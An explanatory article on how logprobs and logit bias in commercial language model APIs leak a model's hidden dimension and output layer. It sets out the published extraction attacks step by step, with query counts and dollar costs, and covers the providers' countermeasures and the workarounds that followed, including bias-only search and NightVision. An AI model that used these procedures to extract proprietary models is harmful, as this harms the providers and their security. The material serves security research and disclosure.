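# Logit leakage from language model APIs as a vulnerability and as a means of accountability

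## What does a language model API return, and why does that reveal anything about the model?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a given text continues. Companies such as OpenAI and Google keep their commercial models on their own servers and sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's program send a prompt and receive the model's reply. Several of these APIs have also offered the probability the model assigned to each word of the reply and to the most likely alternatives. Logit leakage is the disclosure of information about a model's internal structure through these probabilities.

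Two research groups described the leak in March 2024. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the complete last layer of two OpenAI models. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, estimated the internal size of a third. Both relied on the same linear algebra, which follows from how a typical language model computes its next word.

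### From a prompt to the next token

Language models work on tokens, which are chunks of text. An English token may be a single letter, part of a word or a whole word, according to OpenAI's *Advanced usage* guide. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. LLaMA, a family of models from Meta, has 32,000, and GPT-4 has about 100,000.

Suppose a prompt ends with "The ship sailed into the". The network condenses the whole prompt into a list of numbers called the hidden vector. The length of this list, d, is known as the model's hidden dimension, width or embedding size. In the LLaMA models, d ranges from 4,096 to 8,192. The prompt can affect the choice of the next token only through these d numbers.

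The last weight matrix of the network, the output layer, turns the hidden vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The matrix is a table of weights with a row for every token and a column for every entry of the hidden vector. To compute the logit for the token " harbour", the model multiplies each weight in that token's row by the matching entry of the hidden vector and adds up the products. A logit can be positive or negative, and only its difference from the logits of other tokens matters.

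The softmax function then turns the list of logits into probabilities. For token i, with logit z_i,

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_v))

where v is the size of the vocabulary. The exponential makes every term positive and the division makes the results sum to one. The serving software picks a token, usually by a random draw that follows these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the computation again for the next position. So every token in a reply has its own hidden vector and its own full list of logits.

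APIs usually report the logarithm of the probability, called the log-probability or logprob. A probability of 0.5 has a logprob of −0.69, and a probability of 0.01 has a logprob of −4.61.

### Top-k logprobs and logit bias

Commercial APIs do not return the full list, which for GPT-4 would be about 100,000 numbers for every token of the reply. Finlayson and colleagues suppose that providers withhold it mainly because it is expensive to send, and perhaps also to prevent abuse, since a competitor can train its own model to imitate the full probabilities. Customers instead get top-k logprobs, the logprobs of only the k most likely tokens at each position. The OpenAI API that Carlini and colleagues attacked returned five. In the October 2026 version of *Create chat completion*, OpenAI's reference page for one of its text interfaces, the maximum is 20, though support for such settings differs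 by model, particularly among the newer reasoning models.

Customers have ordinary reasons to want these numbers. OpenAI's guide *Using logprobs* gives the example of a program that sorts news articles into categories. If the model answers "Sports" with a probability of 0.98, the program can file the article. If "Sports" has a probability of 0.41 and "Business" 0.38, the program can set the article aside for a person to look at. The model answers "Sports" in both cases, so the program needs the logprobs to tell them apart.

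The other API feature that matters is logit bias, which lets the user add a chosen number to the logits of chosen tokens before the softmax. OpenAI accepts values from −100 to 100. A bias of B multiplies a token's odds against every token without a bias by exp(B). A bias of 1 makes a token about 2.7 times as likely relative to the others, and a bias of −100 shrinks its odds by a factor of more than 10^43. The simplest use is to block a token, and OpenAI explains in a help article that a bias of −100 will in most cases keep it out of the reply. Researchers also use logit bias to steer generation and to imitate the effect of further training without changing the model's weights.

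Although neither feature looks dangerous, a user who can raise any token's logit can push that token into the top k and read a value that the limit on k would otherwise hide. With enough queries, the user can collect the values for every token.

### The low-rank constraint

The computation in the output layer fits in one line. Write W for the output layer, with v rows and d columns, and h for the hidden vector. Then

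logits = W × h

The leak comes entirely from this multiplication. Multiplying W by h mixes the columns of W, adding h_1 times the first column, h_2 times the second, and so on up to h_d times the last. The prompt affects only the amounts in the mixture, because the columns are fixed weights of the model. Every list of logits the model can produce is therefore a mixture of the same d columns.

A list of v logits is a point in a space with v dimensions, but the mixtures of d columns fill only a subspace with at most d dimensions, which Finlayson and colleagues call the model's image. They prove this by noting that a matrix with d columns has at most d linearly independent columns, so its rank, which is the dimension of the set of outputs, is at most d. This is why the limit is called a "low-rank constraint."

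Carlini and colleagues state the same result in terms of collected outputs. The lists of logits from n different prompts form the columns of a matrix Q = W × H, where the columns of H are the n hidden vectors. The rank of Q cannot exceed d, however many prompts are used. If W and H both have rank d, so does Q. That condition is a mild assumption, which fails only if the hidden vectors or the columns of W lie in a smaller subspace. It fails for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model with published weights, which has a hidden dimension of 768 but, as Carlini and colleagues found, effectively uses only 757.

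The argument holds as long as the last step is a plain matrix multiplication and d is smaller than v. The computation that produces h can be arbitrarily complicated and non-linear.

Finlayson and colleagues give the example of a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 and a hidden dimension d of 4,096, so its outputs occupy only 4,096 of 100,000 dimensions. Once someone has collected 4,096 linearly independent outputs, any later output is a combination of them, and a suitable 4,096 entries of the new output are enough to calculate the other 95,904. The collection also reveals d, because the number of independent outputs grows with each new prompt until it stops at d.

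### Why the softmax does not hide it

Customers see logprobs and not logits, so one might hope that the softmax scrambles the pattern. It does not. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

logprob of token i = z_i − c, with c = log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_v))

and c is the same for every token in the list. The softmax discards only the common level of the logits. Logits of 1, 2 and −1 produce exactly the same probabilities as logits of 11, 12 and 9. Differences come through untouched: the logprob of one token minus the logprob of another equals the difference between their logits.

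The constant c changes from prompt to prompt and is not a linear function of the hidden vector, so a collection of raw logprobs can span d + 1 dimensions instead of d. Finlayson and colleagues remove the extra dimension with the centred log-ratio transform, which subtracts each list's average from every entry in it. The lists then lie in a subspace of at most d dimensions. Subtracting the logprob of one reference token from all the others also removes the extra dimension.

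They also prove the result directly for the probabilities. Probability distributions form a vector space if "adding" two of them means multiplying them entry by entry and rescaling the result to sum to one. The softmax is a linear map into this space, and a linear map cannot turn a d-dimensional space into one with more dimensions.

### A model with three tokens

A toy model makes this concrete. It has a vocabulary of three tokens and a hidden dimension of 1, so the hidden vector is a single number h and the output layer is a single column, W = (1, 2, −1). The logits are h, 2h and −h. Three prompts that lead to three different values of h give these outputs:

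| h | Logits of tokens 1, 2, 3 | Logprobs of tokens 1, 2, 3 | Gap between tokens 2 and 1 | Gap between tokens 3 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, −1 | −1.349, −0.349, −3.349 | 1 | −2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5, 1, −0.5 | −1.104, −0.604, −2.104 | 0.5 | −1 |
| −1 | −1, −2, 1 | −2.170, −3.170, −0.170 | −1 | 2 |

A customer sees only the logprobs. They look irregular, but the gap between tokens 3 and 1 is always −2 times the gap between tokens 2 and 1, because the first gap is −h − h = −2h and the second is 2h − h = h. Someone who has noticed this ratio in a few outputs can use it to calculate token 3's logprob in a new one. If a fourth prompt gives token 1 a logprob of −1.464 and token 2 a logprob of −1.964, the gap is −0.5, so token 3's logprob must be 1 higher than token 1's, at −0.464.

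This prediction is less impressive than it looks with only three tokens, because the probabilities must sum to one and the third would follow from the other two anyway. But the sum rule supplies only one missing value, whatever the size of the vocabulary, while the ratio rule can supply more. If the toy model has a fourth token with weight 3, its gap to token 1 is always twice the gap between tokens 2 and 1, so the same two logprobs yield both of the missing ones. In a model with 100,000 tokens, the sum rule would still fill in one value, while the ratio rule would fill in some 96,000.

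The toy model also shows what logit bias adds. Suppose its API returns only the top two logprobs. At h = 1, the customer sees tokens 2 and 1 and learns nothing directly about token 3. If the customer adds a bias of 3 to token 3, the logits become 1, 2 and 2, and the API returns tokens 2 and 3 with equal logprobs. Subtracting the bias puts token 3 at 3 below token 2, as in the first row of the table.

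The customer cannot get W itself this way. A model with W = (0, 1, −2) would produce the same probabilities for the same h, and so would one with W = (2, 4, −2) if its values of h were half as large. The outputs determine the shape of the subspace but not which numbers inside the model generate it.

### What providers kept secret

The large providers had decided not to publish their models' hidden dimensions. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the model's results on dozens of exams but no details of its architecture, size, training hardware and computing power, training data or training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4" as its reasons. It said it planned to share further technical details with outside parties who could advise it on weighing those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

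Google did the same with PaLM 2, which it launched the same year. TechCrunch noted at the launch that Google had disclosed no parameter count, although the figure for the first PaLM, 540 billion, was public. According to Google's technical report, as quoted by Carlini and colleagues, the details of size and architecture "are withheld from external publication"; the quotation includes no reason. Carlini and colleagues attribute such secrecy in general to the expense of training these models and to the fact that knowing more about a target makes it easier to attack. The hidden dimension is fairly directly relevant to the commercial concern because it often correlates with a model's total number of parameters.

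The two groups drew opposite conclusions from the same mathematics. Carlini and colleagues treated the leak as a security flaw and warned the affected providers before publishing, and Google and OpenAI then restricted their APIs. Finlayson and colleagues saw no need for providers to change their practice. They preferred to see the leak as a feature that providers might choose to keep, because a model's image can serve as a signature that customers use to check what they are buying.

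## What did the 2024 disclosures recover from production models, and how?

Carlini and colleagues devised the method in 2020 but saw no interesting use for it until October 2023, when they realised it would work on the APIs behind products such as ChatGPT. They built a proof of concept in November. In December they notified every provider they knew to be vulnerable, as well as several popular services that were not vulnerable to this attack, in case a variant worked on them. They then waited 90 days before publishing, a standard period in computer security that gives companies time to fix a flaw. Google changed its API after that period, OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024, and the paper came out the same month.

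Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta found the same weakness independently. They collected outputs from OpenAI's API between 1 and 19 February 2024, when OpenAI knew about the flaw but had not yet closed it. Their paper also appeared in March. Carlini and colleagues saw the independent discovery as a reason to publish, because the flaw exists whether or not anyone reports it, and an attacker could find it just as a second group had.

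Pieces of the method were already public. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) had described how to recover a model's full next-token probabilities through logit bias. They used the probabilities to reconstruct hidden prompts, the instructions that a service places before the user's text without showing them. Two more works with similar procedures came out during the 90 days, one of them a software package by Justin Chiu, a co-author of the inversion paper. In 2021, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues had used nearly the same algebra to reconstruct the last layer of models whose earlier layers were public.

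Earlier attacks that copied a network's weights precisely had not been demonstrated on a large commercial model. They worked only on small networks and required the attacker to input arbitrary real numbers, which a text API does not allow. Carlini and colleagues admit that they, like most people in the field, had dismissed such attacks as impractical. Their paper appeared in July 2024 at ICML, a large machine learning conference, and the TWIML AI podcast episode *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model with Nicholas Carlini* lists it among that year's best paper winners.

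### Rebuilding the full list of logits

Suppose that the most likely next token after some prompt is R (for "reference"), and that a customer wants to know the logit of an improbable token i. The API returns five logprobs and i is not among them. The customer sends the prompt again with a bias of B on token i, large enough to lift it into the top five. The answer now contains both tokens:

logprob of i = z_i + B − c′

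logprob of R = z_R − c′

Here c′ is the softmax constant of the biased query. It differs from the constant of the original query, because the bias has changed one of the logits, but it cancels when the customer subtracts one line from the other:

z_R − z_i = (logprob of R) − (logprob of i) + B

If a customer adds a bias of 20 to token i, and the API reports log probabilities of −0.05 for i and −3.05 for the top token R, then i's logit without the bias is 17 below R's (−3.05 + 0.05 + 20 = 17). This makes R about 24 million times as likely as i without the bias. If an ordinary query gives R a probability of 0.97, i has a probability of about 4 in 100 million. The customer can calculate this even though the API reports only the five most likely tokens.

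The formula for this step in the main text of the paper by Carlini and colleagues has the wrong sign because it subtracts B instead of adding it. On the numbers above, it would give −23, which puts the top token 23 below a token it outranks. The version in the paper by Finlayson and colleagues is correct. The error must be a typesetting or transcription mistake, since the weights that Carlini's group extracted match the real ones.

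One query can bias four tokens at once, with R taking the fifth place in the top five, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries per prompt. Both groups also found a way to measure a fifth token in each query, by using the fact that all the probabilities sum to one instead of comparing each token with R. This should take fewer queries, but a large bias gives the five boosted tokens almost all of the probability, and the calculation depends on the tiny remainder, which rounding errors swamp. When Carlini and colleagues compared the two methods, the one with a reference token recovered logits that agreed with the true values to 23 bits on average and used 0.25 queries per logit. The other method reached 11.5 bits and used 0.64 queries per logit, because some queries had to be repeated with a different bias.

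A single query could also return several lists of logits. The customer puts a very large bias on some token x and a somewhat smaller one on four others. The model then has to answer "x x x x …", and the API reports the four other tokens at each position. Each position counts as a new prompt because the text before it is one x longer. Until 2023, customers could also get several lists from one query through a setting called echo, which made OpenAI's API return logprobs for the tokens of the prompt as well as the reply. OpenAI then stopped allowing echo and logprobs together.

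Finlayson and colleagues faced a different problem, an API that can return slightly different numbers for the same query. They made sure each answer included the logprobs of the same two unbiased tokens. The difference between these logprobs should stay the same whatever bias the other tokens get, so if it changes between two answers, the answers come from different lists of logits and the customer should not combine them.

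Carlini and colleagues showed that logits can be recovered even from an API that returns only the logprob of the most likely token and accepts only two bias values, 0 and −1. The customer sends the same prompt twice, once without a bias and once with a bias of −1 on token t. The bias makes every other token slightly more likely, including the top one, and the size of the increase depends on how likely t was. If t had a probability of 0.01, the top token's logprob rises by about 0.0063. The method is imprecise because the rise can be tiny, about 0.000000006 for a token with a probability of one in a hundred million. It recovered only 6.1 bits of precision on average.

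The procedure of Morris and colleagues needs no logprobs. It raises the bias on a token until the model picks that token as its top choice, then uses binary search to find the smallest bias that has this effect, which equals the gap between that token's logit and the top token's. Each step of the search takes one query, and the search is repeated for every token in the vocabulary. When Carlini's group measured a search of this kind, it took ten queries per logit, compared with a quarter of a query with logprobs. Faster searches exist, and they became important once the providers had changed their APIs.

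### Stacking the outputs and finding the drop

Once the customer can obtain complete outputs, they collect them for many different prompts and make each output a column of a matrix. The rank of this matrix stops growing at d, so the customer has to collect more than d outputs without knowing d in advance. Finlayson and colleagues found that about 1,000 more than d was plenty.

Computing the rank of the matrix would work in exact arithmetic, but real outputs contain rounding errors, and a few are enough to make every column look independent of the others. The standard tool is the singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into separate directions and gives each a singular value, a number that measures how much the columns vary along it. For the three outputs of the toy model in the previous section (width 1, three tokens), the singular values are 3.24, 0 and 0 after each output's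 average is subtracted. A real model has d sizeable values followed by a long tail of values near zero, so the customer sorts them by size and finds d from the position of the sudden drop.

Logits for somewhat more than d tokens per prompt are enough to find a model's width d, because a matrix with d + 1 rows can already show that the rank is d and no more. For ada, a small OpenAI model with a width of 1,024 and a vocabulary of about 50,000, collecting 1,024 tokens for each of 1,024 prompts at four tokens per query takes some 260,000 queries, while collecting the full vocabulary would take some 13 million. Carlini and colleagues report totals consistent with these estimates: under 2 million queries to find ada's dimension and under 20 million to recover its whole output layer.

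Both groups tried the method on models with published weights so they could check the results. Finlayson and colleagues tested three Pythia models with widths from 512 to 1,024, using a different one-token prompt for each output. The singular values dropped exactly at the true width each time. On a Pythia model with a width of 2,048, Carlini and colleagues found the drop at 2,047 and attributed the missing dimension to the model's type of normalisation.

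Besides a model's width, an outsider can learn which kind of normalisation it uses to rescale the hidden vector just before the output layer. The two common kinds are LayerNorm and RMSNorm. LayerNorm first subtracts the vector's average from all its entries, which removes one dimension, and RMSNorm does not. Most models with LayerNorm then add a fixed vector learned in training, which restores the lost dimension. Carlini and colleagues saw that they could undo the restoration by subtracting the average output from every output, since the fixed vector is the same in all of them and cancels. If the measured number of dimensions then falls by one, the model uses LayerNorm. The test gave the right answer for GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA models, and gave no false positive on Gopher-7B, which uses RMSNorm with such fixed vectors.

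Large providers often store each weight in 8 or 4 bits to save memory, which introduces small errors throughout the model. When Carlini's group compressed LLaMA-7B this way, they recovered the same width with the same number of queries as at the usual 16 bits. The recovery method can slightly underestimate the specified width, because it counts only the dimensions a model uses to a noticeable degree. It gave GPT-2 Small a width of 757 instead of 768, although a more precise computation shows all 768 dimensions, with the last dozen or so extremely faint.

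### Why the output layer comes out only up to an unknown matrix

The same decomposition also yields the output layer, in a scrambled form. It writes the matrix of outputs as Q = U × Σ × Vᵀ, where Σ contains the singular values and U and V contain the directions. Since Q is also W × H, the true output layer times the collected hidden vectors, one can move V to the other side and get

U × Σ = W × (H × V) = W × G

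The customer can compute the left side, which has a row for every token and a column for each of the d dimensions, like the real layer. But it differs from W by a factor of G, a d by d matrix that depends on hidden vectors the customer never sees.

A small example shows why no calculation on the same outputs can remove G. Suppose a model of width 2 has three tokens, whose rows in the output layer are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). If the hidden vector is (3, 5), the logits are 3, 5 and 8. A second model has the rows (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 2), and its earlier layers produce (−2, 5) for the same prompt. Its logits are −2 + 5 = 3, 5 and −2 + 10 = 8. If the earlier layers of the two models always differ in this way, the models give identical logits for every prompt, and no customer can tell from them which model is on the server.

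Carlini and colleagues prove that, for the common kinds of transformer, the architecture of practically all current language models, two models can have different output layers and still give the same API answers. They construct the second model from the first by multiplying what every layer writes into the hidden vector by an invertible matrix, and applying its inverse where the next layer reads that vector.

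The scrambling preserves linear relations between tokens' rows in the extracted layer, but not the rows' lengths or the angles between them. In both versions of the example, the third token's row is the sum of the other two, but the first two rows are at right angles in one model and at 45 degrees in the other. The loss of angles matters because researchers often use them to judge how similarly a model treats two tokens.

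Normalisation makes it possible to narrow the ambiguity to a rotation, which preserves lengths and angles. It gives hidden vectors a fixed or very nearly fixed length, so they lie on or very near a sphere, which the output layer stretches into an ellipsoid. Anyone who can work out the ellipsoid's shape can undo the stretching. Carlini's group showed that this works on a Pythia model with 14 million parameters, but they considered it prohibitive for large production models because an ellipsoid has many more unknowns than a flat subspace. For a width of 1,024, the procedure needs about 526,000 complete outputs, while the simple version needs a little over 1,024.

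Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, re-examined how much computation and how many queries the extraction takes. They found that the original fitting procedure sometimes failed on small models because it could return a surface that was not an ellipsoid, and they replaced it with one that always returns an ellipsoid. The new procedure recovered the parameters accurately on a model with one million parameters and a width of 64. But computing time grows with the sixth power of the width, so going from 64 to 4,096 multiplies it by about 69 billion, and the number of queries grows faster than the cube of the width. They call the extraction infeasible in practice for large models, but say they cannot rule out an undiscovered shortcut.

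Two other ideas for determining the layer are untested on production models. Finlayson and colleagues (2024) proposed assuming that all rows of the output layer have about the same length, which would also leave only a rotation undetermined. Pythia provides some evidence for this, since its row lengths fall within a narrow range. Carlini and colleagues suggested using the fact that weights may be stored in 4 or 8 bits. Of the infinitely many possible versions of the layer, only the true one should consist entirely of values that this low precision allows. Finding it is a type of problem that is intractable in general, although particular cases may be easier.

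The method does not recover the layers before the final one, because they all contain non-linear operations. Carlini and colleagues think it probably cannot be extended directly to the whole model.

### What came out of OpenAI's models

Carlini's group tested five OpenAI models that were available on 1 January 2024. It chose them because it could not get advance permission to test any other production models. The group says the attack could also work on Google's PaLM-2, but the only production models it published results for are OpenAI's.

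| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding the dimension | Cost of extracting the output layer | Error in the extracted layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 | 0.0005 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 | 0.0007 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) | not carried out |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) | not carried out |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) | not carried out |

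OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were exactly right. The group published the first three because OpenAI had since retired those models and publishing their dimensions could do no more harm. It withheld the two gpt-3.5-turbo dimensions at OpenAI's request.

Carlini and colleagues contradict themselves about which output layers they extracted. In the text they write that both attacks, one recovering the layer's dimension and the other the whole layer, worked on all five models. In the results table they give only estimated costs for extracting the whole layer from three of the models, and mark that attack as not implemented "to preserve security of the weights". The table is more reliable, because it contains no error figures for those three, and the abstract also claims the complete layer only for the other two, ada and babbage. The often repeated price of under $2,000 for the output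 layer of gpt-3.5-turbo is therefore a projection, and it applies to the cheaper of the model's two versions. One likely reason the chat version costs more is that it adds seven tokens of overhead to each query, on top of the minimum of one token in and one out.

For ada and babbage, the extracted weights match the real ones very closely. The error in the last column is the root mean square difference between the two, after the group aligned them with the best-fitting matrix G. The alignment alone cannot explain the match, because for ada G has about one million entries and the layer has about 51 million. Adjusting one million numbers cannot bring 51 million unrelated ones into agreement to three decimal places.

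The group later applied their test for the type of normalisation to the logprobs they had saved from ada and babbage, and found LayerNorm in both. They could not test gpt-3.5-turbo because they had deleted its data for security reasons before they thought of the test.

### The public estimate for gpt-3.5-turbo

Finlayson and colleagues had no agreement with OpenAI and published what they found. They collected nearly 6,000 complete outputs from version 0125 of gpt-3.5-turbo. The singular values dropped between index 4,600 and 4,650, but the researchers concluded that the model's width was about 4,096. Their abstract puts the cost for this model at under $1,000.

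Lowering the estimate from 4,600 to 4,096 rests on a guess that some of the data were faulty. Designers traditionally set the width to a power of two, and 4,096 is the nearest one. Errors in the collection, whether in the researchers' code or on OpenAI's side, can only raise the count, because a corrupted output will usually point in a new direction. If 504 outputs were corrupted, a model with a width of 4,096 would appear to have a width of 4,600. This explanation is coherent, but it would require more than 8% of the outputs to be corrupted, and Finlayson and colleagues did not identify any that were.

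In *Inferring the model dimension of API-protected LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Erdil (2024) proposed 4,608 instead, which is 512 × 9. OpenAI may have been running the model on Nvidia's A100 chip, which splits matrix multiplications among 108 processing units. Because 108 is also divisible by 9, a width with a factor of 9 would use the chip efficiently. Erdil gave the figure about even odds. It falls inside the measured range, so accepting it means assuming few or no corrupted outputs. However, the hardware argument is circumstantial, and Erdil looked for a number that fitted the measurement after the measurement was known. Still, 4,608 seems the more natural reading of the data.

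Whether the width is 4,096 or 4,608 hardly matters for estimating the model's size, which is what interests competitors. Erdil estimates the parameter count of an ordinary model as ten times the number of layers times the square of the width, so the larger width raises the result by about a quarter. Finlayson and colleagues, who compared gpt-3.5-turbo with known models of width 4,096, and Erdil, using his formula, both arrive at around 7 billion parameters. But this counts only the parameters that are active for a given token, and the width gives no information about the rest. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its sub-networks, and if gpt-3.5-turbo is of this kind, Erdil thinks its total could easily be three or four times higher.

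No confirmed width for gpt-3.5-turbo is public. OpenAI confirmed the widths of the instruct and 1106 versions to Carlini's group, but Finlayson and colleagues measured a different version, 0125. Even if OpenAI released the withheld numbers, they would settle the dispute between 4,096 and 4,608 only if the company had kept the same width across versions.

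## What did providers change, and what can outsiders still learn?

The 2024 extraction relied on using logit bias and logprobs in the same query. Google and OpenAI kept both settings but limited their use together. Carlini and colleagues call this the simplest defence, and say it makes the extraction considerably more expensive but not impossible. OpenAI had similarly limited the use of echo with logprobs in 2023, while still allowing either alone. Anthropic had nothing to change because it had never offered logit bias.

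### How OpenAI separated the two settings

A provider could enforce such a limit by refusing every query that contains both settings. OpenAI's API instead seems to accept both, but calculate the logprobs as if the customer had set no bias.

The evidence for this comes from developers who ran into the change. In *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user explained that a bias of −100 removes a token from the list of top logprobs. A later reply reported that this no longer worked as of 4 March 2024, the day after OpenAI's change, and that the API now returned up to 20 logprobs instead of 5. In a second thread, *Logit_bias not working as expected*, a developer described the same behaviour and traced it to the paper by Carlini and colleagues. Carlini and colleagues write only that OpenAI limited combined queries, so the exact mechanism is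 inferred from users' tests. The two accounts agree, though, and the date makes a coincidence unlikely.

The earlier example of a token with a probability of about 4 in 100 million shows why this blocks the original method. A bias of 20 still makes that token the model's most likely choice, so it appears in the reply. But the API now lists the top 20 tokens by their probabilities before the bias. R comes first at 0.97, and the improbable token is not on the list. The longer list does not help either, because the API returns the same 20 tokens whatever the bias, and finding the model's width requires more values per prompt than the width itself.

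The protection also requires the API to withhold the unbiased logprob of any token that appears in the reply only because of the bias. Otherwise, a customer could force out each token in turn and read its logprob directly, using one query per token.

### What the APIs return now

On OpenAI's newer models, logprobs are scarcer mainly because of reasoning, the hidden text that many recent models generate before their visible answer. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-5.4*, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 return logprobs only when reasoning effort is "none", the default for both. Requesting logprobs at any other setting, or from the older GPT-5 models, produces an error. The same restrictions apply to temperature, which controls how random the choice of the next token is. In August 2025 Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, listed logprobs and logit bias as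 unsupported on all reasoning models.

Hidden reasoning would make the extraction harder even if the API returned logprobs for the answer. The hidden vector depends on all the text before it, including the reasoning, which usually differs from one call to the next. Two calls with the same prompt would therefore usually return parts of two different lists of logits, which the customer could not combine into one.

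In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a developer who tried both settings on OpenAI's gpt-5-chat-latest found that the model accepted logit bias but not logprobs. OpenAI has since announced that it will shut the model down on 23 July 2026.

It is less clear how many logprobs the later GPT-5 models return when reasoning is off. In spring 2026, developers in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* found that GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-codex and GPT-5.4 all returned the logprob of the generated token, but gave a server error when asked for two or more top logprobs. One developer later got 20 from GPT-5.4, while GPT-5.4-mini still failed. The failures look more like a fault than a policy, because the errors were generic and OpenAI's API has a separate message for settings that a model does not allow.

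Two papers conflict on how much providers still expose. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states that most commercial providers now return only one logprob per generated token and no longer let users set a bias. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the prompt "x" to all 813 endpoints listed on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, and 710 replied. When they repeated the request and asked for logprobs, 164 of the 710 (23%) returned between 5 and 20 per token. These included OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series and every available model from xAI, the maker of Grok.

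Timing explains part of the difference. Chauvin's group did its survey in 2025, before GPT-5.4 existed, and Ellis's group published in July 2026. The API that Ellis and colleagues describe matches what a GPT-5.2 customer would have seen in spring 2026. But GPT-4.1 is still on sale, and OpenAI's reference page for October 2026 gives no shutdown date for it.

The groups also had different aims. Chauvin's group measured what endpoints return, whereas Ellis's group needed a strict assumption to test an attack. Ellis and colleagues support their claim that providers restrict both settings by citing Carlini and colleagues, who describe only a limit on combining them. The claim is too strong as a description of the market, though it understates the restrictions on models that return no logprobs at all.

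The 23% also needs care because it counts endpoints, not customers. After the survey, Chauvin and colleagues report monitoring 189 endpoints through their logprobs. Of these, 151 belonged to six companies, such as Chutes and Nebius, that mainly host models with published weights. Anyone can look up such a model's width, so its host has no secret to protect. Only 34 belonged to OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which serve their own models. Anthropic, Google and the French developer Mistral were not among the ten providers.

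Google is not on that list, but it did return logprobs. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, Zhang, Rando and colleagues analyzed Google's Gemini 2.0 with a method that needs 20 logprobs.

| Model or service | Logprobs per token | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | 20 | Chauvin and colleagues, 2025 |
| OpenAI GPT-5.1 | At least 5 | *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, spring 2026 |
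| OpenAI GPT-5.2, reasoning off | 1 | Same thread |
| OpenAI GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 1, and 20 in a later test | Same thread |
| OpenAI GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, reasoning on | None | OpenAI, 2026 |
| Microsoft Azure | 5 | Chauvin and colleagues, 2025 |
| xAI, all models on OpenRouter | 8 | Chauvin and colleagues, 2025 |
| DeepSeek, its own endpoint | 20 | Chauvin and colleagues, 2025 |
| Google Gemini 2.0 | 20 | Zhang and colleagues, 2026 |

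The 2025 figures may have changed since. Chauvin's group saw one such change in September 2025, when OpenAI introduced a minimum reply length for GPT-4.1 on OpenRouter within a single hour.

### Extraction with logit bias alone

A customer who can set a bias but sees no useful logprobs has to infer the logits from the tokens the model picks. The binary search described earlier does this for one token at a time. Each reply shows only whether the model picked the boosted token, so it gives at most one bit of information.

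Carlini and colleagues sped this up by boosting many tokens at once. OpenAI's API accepted biases on up to 300 tokens per request, so a reply showing which of the 300 won could provide up to about 8 bits of information. Their fastest method of this kind recovered logits to 18 bits of precision with 3.7 queries per logit, while the simple search took 10 queries per logit and reached only 7.2 bits. They calculate that the fast method is within a factor of two of the best possible.

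With logprobs, the same group had needed only a quarter of a query per logit, so the restriction multiplies the number of queries by about 15. The group says the attack is ten times cheaper with both settings. Measuring the width of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct had cost about $200, and the restriction would raise that to between $2,000 and $3,000, which might deter a student but would hardly matter to a competitor.

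Finlayson and colleagues object that most of the extra cost arises only once. A customer who already knows the model's image can calculate the full output for a new prompt from the values of only d tokens, where d is the model's width.

For a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, with a vocabulary of 100,000, an assumed width of 4,096 and five logprobs per query, they estimate that this reduces the calls needed for a full output from 20,000 to about 800. Collecting the image would cost around $410 to $512, depending on the method, and one customer can publish it for everyone else.

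The figure of 800 assumes an API that still returns logprobs for boosted tokens, which OpenAI's apparently no longer does. On the restricted API, at 3.7 queries per logit, a full output takes about 370,000 calls without the image and about 15,000 with it. Those 15,000 calls are still fewer than a customer without the image needed before March 2024.

Collecting the image has become more expensive and would now take about 1.5 billion calls, or some $7,600 at the price per call that Finlayson and colleagues assume. Their own estimate without logprobs is higher, at $16,384, because it uses the simple search. They also mistakenly allow eight calls per token, which is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the search range to the desired precision. A search that halves the range at each step needs the base-2 logarithm, which is about 27.

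In practice the shortcut would be somewhat less efficient than these figures suggest. Outputs contain rounding errors, and calculating a full output from exactly 4,096 numbers can magnify those errors badly, so a careful customer would read more tokens than the minimum. The image also goes out of date whenever the provider retrains the output layer.

Finlayson and colleagues thought that removing logit bias entirely would be an effective defense, since in 2024 nobody knew how to recover full outputs without it. They advised against removing it because customers have legitimate uses for the setting. Carlini and colleagues were less sure that removal would be enough, and suggested that other settings, such as an unrestricted temperature, might leak logits through a series of queries.

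### Measuring width from one logprob per token

Ellis and colleagues turned this suggestion into a working method called NightVision. It assumes that the customer cannot set a bias and sees only the logprob of the token that the model generated, so the customer can learn a token's logprob only when the model happens to produce it.

The method therefore needs prompts that almost any token could follow. Ellis and colleagues made them by joining five random characters from scripts and symbol sets such as Arabic, Braille, emoji and mathematical signs. Models have rarely seen such strings in training, so they make no firm prediction. In one example, the 100 most likely next tokens had a combined probability of 68%. Raising the temperature to 2, the highest value that most APIs allow, reduced this to 14%. After a more ordinary prompt, the figures were 95% and 34%.

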